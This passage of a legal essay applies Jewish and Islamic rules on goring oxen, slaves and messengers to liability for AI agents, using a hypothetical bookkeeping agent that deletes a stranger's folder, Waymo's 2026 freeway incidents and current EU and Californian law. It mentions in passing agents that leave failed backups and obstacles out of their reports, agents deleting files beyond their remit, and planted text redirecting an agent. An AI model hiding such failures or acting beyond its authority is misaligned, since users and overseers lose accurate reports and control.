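| The user switched off a confirmation step and went to bed | Deployer pays 100,000 and can claim it from the user | User pays 100,000 | The user is a second keeper, or has turned an animal loose on a road |

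In the first incident, the agent is like a harmless ox if the deletion was out of character. Half the loss is 50,000, but the payment can't exceed the agent's value of 5,000, so the architect bears the other 95,000. She might not get even the 5,000, because half damages are a fine, and a deployer that reported the incident itself would owe nothing.

This seems more like an ordinary slip, because the user asked the agent to delete files and it deleted the wrong ones. That description would fit less well if he had asked for an invoice. So the 95,000 depends on whether a court thinks the agent was doing its normal work in the wrong place or doing something strange.

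Under the Mejelle, a Hanafi code, the architect would recover nothing in either case, because the agent chose the folder itself. The other three Sunni schools might treat the missing confirmation step like an animal pen left open at night and hold the deployer liable for the whole loss.

If customers had complained to the deployer about deletions on three earlier days, the agent's habit would be known, and the deployer would owe 100,000 under both traditions. After only one complaint, the deployer would still owe 100,000 under the Mejelle if the agent already had a bad reputation. Under the Jewish rule for unusual damage, the agent would still count as harmless, and the deployer would owe 5,000.

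**Undisclosed habit.** Suppose instead that the earlier deletions happened to other companies' customers, and only the developer heard about them. The deployer owes nothing, like a borrower who did not know that the ox he borrowed was a gorer, and the developer owes 100,000. If the deployer had heard rumours but did not know the full record, each would owe 50,000.

This result holds only because the developer rented the agent out. If it had sold the agent, the sale would have cleared the agent's record. The deployer would owe 5,000, and the developer would owe nothing unless the developer's silence made the sale void. A court that borrowed these rules would have to ignore whether the contract said "licence" or "sale", because otherwise developers would all choose to sell.

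**Harmful instruction.** The architect fares badly under Jewish law, as the table shows. Setting another person's dog on a victim counts as indirect damage, so the user who ordered the deletion would owe nothing in court. Maimonides made the dog's owner pay half, because someone who knows his dog will bite when incited shouldn't leave it free. The same criticism fairly applies to a deployer whose agent carries out any order it receives, though the cap would still reduce the payment to 5,000.

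Ravina's rule about the courtyard gives a better answer. No law binds the agent, so whoever used it is responsible for the wrong, and the user pays 100,000. The comparison with a dog fails because an agent that understands a written order is much more reliable than a dog. If the user can count on the agent to delete what he names, he has acted almost directly.

**Unsupervised use.** Here the deployer included a confirmation step, but the user switched it off. Jewish law lets the victim sue a keeper who passed the ox on to someone else, and the keeper can then sue that person. The architect would therefore collect from the deployer, a company she can identify, and the deployer would bear the risk that the user can't pay. Under the Mejelle she would have to find the user, who could reply that the agent strayed by itself.

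An owner who hands his ox to a child remains liable, because a child can't guard it. The deployer should likewise remain liable if the confirmation step showed the user four hundred file names that meant nothing to him, because such a step doesn't transfer the job of guarding to the user.

The results under the rules on slaves and appointed agents hardly change with these facts. Under Islamic surrender, the architect receives about 5,000 in every row, and under the rabbinic rule on slaves she receives nothing from the firms. The animal rules are more useful for dividing responsibility because they depend on what each party knew and could control.

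### What counts as a warning

An ox became forewarned when witnesses testified about it in court. The driverless taxi fleet run by Alphabet's Waymo is the best public example of an AI system acquiring a similar record. The early dates below come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. The autumn dates come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

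| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One entry into a closed freeway construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software, and freeway driving resumed from 25 June |
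| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

If Waymo's fleet is treated as a single ox, it became forewarned under Rabbi Judah's test on 18 May, the third day on which its cars drove into closed zones. Rabbi Meir counted attacks rather than days, so he would have called it forewarned on 19 April. On either view, the fleet was forewarned before the autumn incidents, and Waymo would have owed the full loss if a car had then hit a road worker.

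There are two doubts about this. First, Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events behind the November recall, and an ox that charges and misses has not gored anyone. Counting near misses is an extrapolation, but a sensible one, since the record exists to show what the animal is likely to do. Second, a fleet may not count as one ox. If every car is a separate animal, thirteen entries spread over thousands of cars might leave each car classed as harmless.

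### Does one copy's failure warn the owners of the others?

Waymo treated its cars as a group rather than as separate animals. In its report to NHTSA, it listed the defect in all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver, and left out cars that couldn't. California's order covered only that state, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but in November Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counts five such areas.

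The rabbis treated the wolf and the lion as forewarned from the start because everyone knows what such animals do. This category fits identical copies of an AI agent better than the ox does. Two oxen may differ in temper, but two copies of the same software behave much the same way in the same conditions, so a failure by one copy is evidence about all of them. This is an extrapolation, because the rabbis relied on common knowledge of a species, not on one animal's history.

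Evidence about every copy of a system does not count as notice to every owner. Waymo reported that it had no other owners to notify because it owned all the affected cars. By contrast, the developer of a model that thousands of companies use may be the only party that hears about failures from all of them. Under the rule for the borrowed ox, the developer would bear the loss until it told the deployers, who would bear it afterwards.

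That gives the developer a strong reason to disclose what it knows, but also a reason to disclose too much. It could publish a list of two hundred possible failures and claim to have warned everyone about everything. The rabbis' narrow reading of an ox's record would limit this, since an ox forewarned for its right horn was not forewarned for its left.

A made-up example shows how closely a disclosure would have to match the harm. A developer announces that in tests its new model more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file, and that extra instructions from the deployer greatly reduce these omissions.

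Suppose the bookkeeping agent ran on this model. If it deleted the wrong folder, the disclosure was no warning, because it concerned something else. But suppose the user had told it to back everything up before deleting, the backup failed, and the agent deleted the folder without mentioning the failure. That is very close to what the developer described. A deployer that had read the announcement and added no instructions of its own would then resemble a borrower who knew that the ox gored. The borrower owes 50,000 if he knew only that it gored, and 100,000 if he knew its full record.

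A strict follower of the Mishnah might object that a laboratory test isn't an incident, because the model hasn't harmed anyone. The objection is weaker under the Mejelle, where liability depends on whether the animal is known to be dangerous and whether somebody told its owner.

Public registers of incidents could give notice, as the neighbour's warning did. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, keeps one that includes an entry for the June recall, *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S* (2026). A register proves that a failure was public, but not that a small company read about it. A neighbour who came to the door left less doubt that the warning had been received.

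### Does an update reset the record?

In Jewish law, selling an ox clears its record of goring. Updating an AI agent is the reverse of a sale, because the owner stays the same but the agent may change.

Whether an update should clear the record therefore depends on why the record is kept. An update that really changes the behaviour should clear a record of the animal's character, but no update should clear a record meant to put the owner on notice, because the owner still remembers what happened. The rule on sales fits the notice theory better, so the closest extrapolation is that updates don't reset the record.

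There is also a practical reason to carry the incident count over from one version to the next, since a company could otherwise release a new version every week and have each incident treated as its first.

American regulators attach the defect to the software version, at least formally. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and set off again while its lights were still flashing. The report describes the defect as present in cars before they received a software update meant to fix it, and states that all of them had already received the update. Yet NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

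The freeway incidents followed the same pattern. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the new entries came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, and called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

The rabbis' rules for losing forewarned status suggest a better approach than a reset. Under Rabbi Judah's rule, the fleet would have been considered harmless again after passing construction zones properly on three days, which it could have done within a week of returning to the freeways. October's incidents would then have started a new count. Under Rabbi Meir's rule, an ox lost the status if children could pull at it without being gored. The equivalent for software would be deliberate tests in the conditions that caused the failure. California's order is closer to Rabbi Meir's rule. It remains in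 force until Waymo, as the owner, shows the department that it has corrected the problem.

### The law now in force

No modern court would decide the architect's case by these rules, and it is not yet clear how most would decide it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found only one formal governance framework written specifically for AI agents, which Singapore released in January 2026. Elsewhere, victims must rely on general law.

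The most important change is the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive replaces rules from 1985. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Software, including AI, will then count as a product, and its manufacturer will have to pay for damage caused by a defect, even without proof of fault.

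The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data, except data used for professional purposes. The architect's drawings were for work, so she would get nothing under it. If the folder had held her family's photographs and restoring them had cost 100,000, she could claim the whole sum. She would have to show that the agent was defective, though the court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses.

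She could claim from the deployer, which put the agent on the market under its own name, and from the developer if its model was the defective part. Each would be liable to her for the full amount, and they would divide it between themselves. The user isn't a manufacturer, so he isn't liable under the directive.

This is more generous than the rules for a harmless ox, since a first incident can cost the company the full 100,000, but it is stricter about the kind of loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. It contrasts this with the bank JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses their AI agents cause.

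According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026), a manufacturer can also be liable under the directive for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software. The manufacturer's duty therefore continues after the sale, whereas under Jewish law someone who sells an ox is no longer responsible for guarding it.

The directive will take effect unevenly. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December, so an agent sold in November remains under the old rules. It also binds governments rather than private firms, so each state has to pass its own law. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, Austria had not yet put its bill before parliament. Until Austria passes the law, a victim there would have to sue under the older one.

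The EU had planned a separate directive to help victims sue over AI when somebody was at fault, but the Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back. Such a directive might have helped the architect, whose data was professional and whose deployer may have been careless.

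California took a narrower step with AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In effect, they can't use the argument that frees the sender of a human wrongdoer from liability, which is that the agent could have refused.

AB 316 leaves open who pays, because defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was more at fault. A deployer's best defence to a first incident is therefore still that it was unforeseeable, but the deployer loses that defence once it has a record of incidents. The Mejelle treats the owner of a bull in roughly the same way.

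A Canadian tribunal rejected much the same argument without relying on any special statute. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after his trip. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

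The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt's case is easier than the architect's. Moffatt was the airline's customer and relied on information on its website, whereas the architect had no dealings with the deployer.

### Modern proposals

Several legal scholars would start from the law of agency, as the rabbis did when they considered messengers. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines that law with the economics of delegation. His example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction leaves open which platforms the agent may use, when it should report back and whether it may pass work on to other agents. The Mejelle's judges filled such gaps by asking what the particular principal would have meant. In the bookkeeping case, "free up space" plainly meant the user's own files.

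Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent will be enough. Pay and punishment don't obviously motivate software, and people can't easily monitor decisions that are made very quickly and that they can't interpret. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a list of harms to avoid, then look for engineering solutions. One is the API, through which one program sends requests to another. In the architect's case, her storage service could have blocked any request to delete files that came from an account other than hers. This is a good way to prevent the loss, but it doesn't settle who pays if the drawings are deleted. It does suggest that the storage service, which none of the ox rules would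 cover, could have guarded the folder most easily.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards of conduct because the agents have no intentions to examine. They would hold the people and companies behind the agents responsible for the results, and they argue that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce anyone's duty of care.

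American law would ordinarily make the bookkeeping company pay 100,000 if a clerk it employed carelessly deleted the folder, so under their principle it should pay the same when its software deletes it. The rabbis would have held the clerk liable instead of the company, but their reasons for that don't apply to software.

Maarten Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) relies on ordinary tort law, under which liability depends on whether each party took reasonable care. The deployer let an agent delete files with no confirmation step, which looks careless, so it would probably owe 100,000. If it had tested the agent thoroughly and required confirmation, it might owe nothing. Courts already know how to apply this test. But a victim who has to prove carelessness may have no idea what happened inside the company, a problem that also troubled the rabbis' later commentators.

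Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a way to find that evidence. They would examine three observable features of an AI system: its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the standard of care. They would then draw a graph linking the system to the developers, fine-tuners (firms that train a model further), deployers and users who shaped it, and use it to divide blame among them without giving the AI system legal status.

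Suppose the logs show that the bookkeeping agent had labelled the folder as belonging to somebody else and deleted it anyway. On this approach, the label would be evidence that the danger was foreseeable, and investigators would use the graph to trace who decided that such a label shouldn't stop a deletion. This is a closer inquiry than the rabbis made, since an ox's past behaviour showed only what its owner should have expected. The method needs good logs and expert witnesses, and it doesn't produce fixed shares such as half and half.

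Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, writes about criminal law, but his proposal to hold users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge resembles the rabbis' list of wild animals. He would also punish people who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards. The user who switched off the confirmation step might fall under either rule, depending on what he thought the step was for.

Other writers propose capping liability with a fund modelled on the Roman peculium, the money a slave managed for his owner. Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, called his version a "digital peculium". Mukherjee and Chang mention the Roman rule as a precedent for tying a master's liability to what he had authorised.

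Suppose the deployer must keep 30,000 in a fund for its agent. After a first incident the architect would get 30,000, six times what she would get under the harmless-ox rule, but she would still bear the other 70,000 of her loss. If the law kept the Roman deduction for debts owed to the master, and the deployer had lent the fund 10,000, she would get only 20,000. Unlike Roman merchants, who could inspect the business before giving credit, she never agreed to the cap.

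A fund would work better if the deployer's liability were capped only until it had been warned. The deployer would then owe 30,000 for a first incident and 100,000 once it knew of the agent's habit. This borrows the distinction between harmless and forewarned animals, but lets a legislature choose the cap instead of using the animal's price. The scheme is an extrapolation, and neither tradition had anything like it.

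### Where the comparison breaks down

Scale is the most serious problem, because a flaw in a model can appear in every copy at once, while an ox can gore only one animal at a time. If a thousand copies of the bookkeeping agent each deleted a stranger's folder in one night, causing a loss of 100,000 each, the total would be 100 million. Under the rule that became Jewish law, even a hundred attacks in one day don't make an ox forewarned, so every copy would still count as harmless. If each copy is worth 5,000, the victims would share 5 million.

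Rabbi Meir's rule works better here. If the copies count as one animal, it is forewarned after three deletions, and the deployer owes the full loss for the other 997, which is 99.7 million. The majority waited for three days because an ox may be in a temper for an afternoon, but that reason doesn't apply to software that repeats the same mistake a thousand times.

Insurance weakens one argument for capping liability. Justinian's *Institutes* and al-Marghinani both defended surrender partly because an owner shouldn't lose everything through his slave. A company that can buy cover for 100,000 doesn't need that protection. Islamic law had a partial equivalent of insurance in the kin group that paid for accidental injuries, but it had no insurer who charged more to a member with a bad record. Modern insurers could do that, which might give companies the same incentive to take care as the rule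 on forewarned oxen. But they would struggle to cover the thousand deletions in one night, because insurance depends on customers not all having the same accident at once.

The old rules also depend on people being able to find out what happened, for example from witnesses who saw the ox gore. An AI agent acts on instructions from several sources. Krook describes how the developer's safeguards and hidden instructions run alongside the user's request. An outsider may also have planted text in a document to redirect the agent. If the developer blames the deployer's instructions and the deployer blames the model, the architect can't check either story. Finding out what happened would be even harder if the agent left obstacles out of its own reports.

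Jewish authorities disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof when an ox was found loose beside a dead one. With AI agents, there is a good reason to put the burden on the companies, because they hold the evidence in their logs. The Malikis gave the same reason for making craftsmen prove that they were not at fault for losing a customer's cloth.

Finally, a court has nothing comparable to an ox to seize. An owner whose ox was stoned lost the animal, but a developer loses nothing when one copy of an agent is deleted, because it still has the model. Seizing the model would hurt every other company that uses it. California's order against Waymo is a better substitute for taking the animal, because a fleet that can't use freeways loses fares.

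Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, consider the harder case of an agent that pays for its own servers and outlives its owner. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell when the owners are abroad or in hiding. A court could likewise seize such an agent's money or "arrest" its software. This could work if the agent has money and runs on servers the court can reach. Unlike a ship, though, the agent can be in several countries at once, and other people may already have copies of it when it is auctioned.

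The slave rules could also rely on the slave's desire to be free and ability to earn money. If the bookkeeping company let its agent earn money to repay the architect, that money would come out of the company's own revenue.
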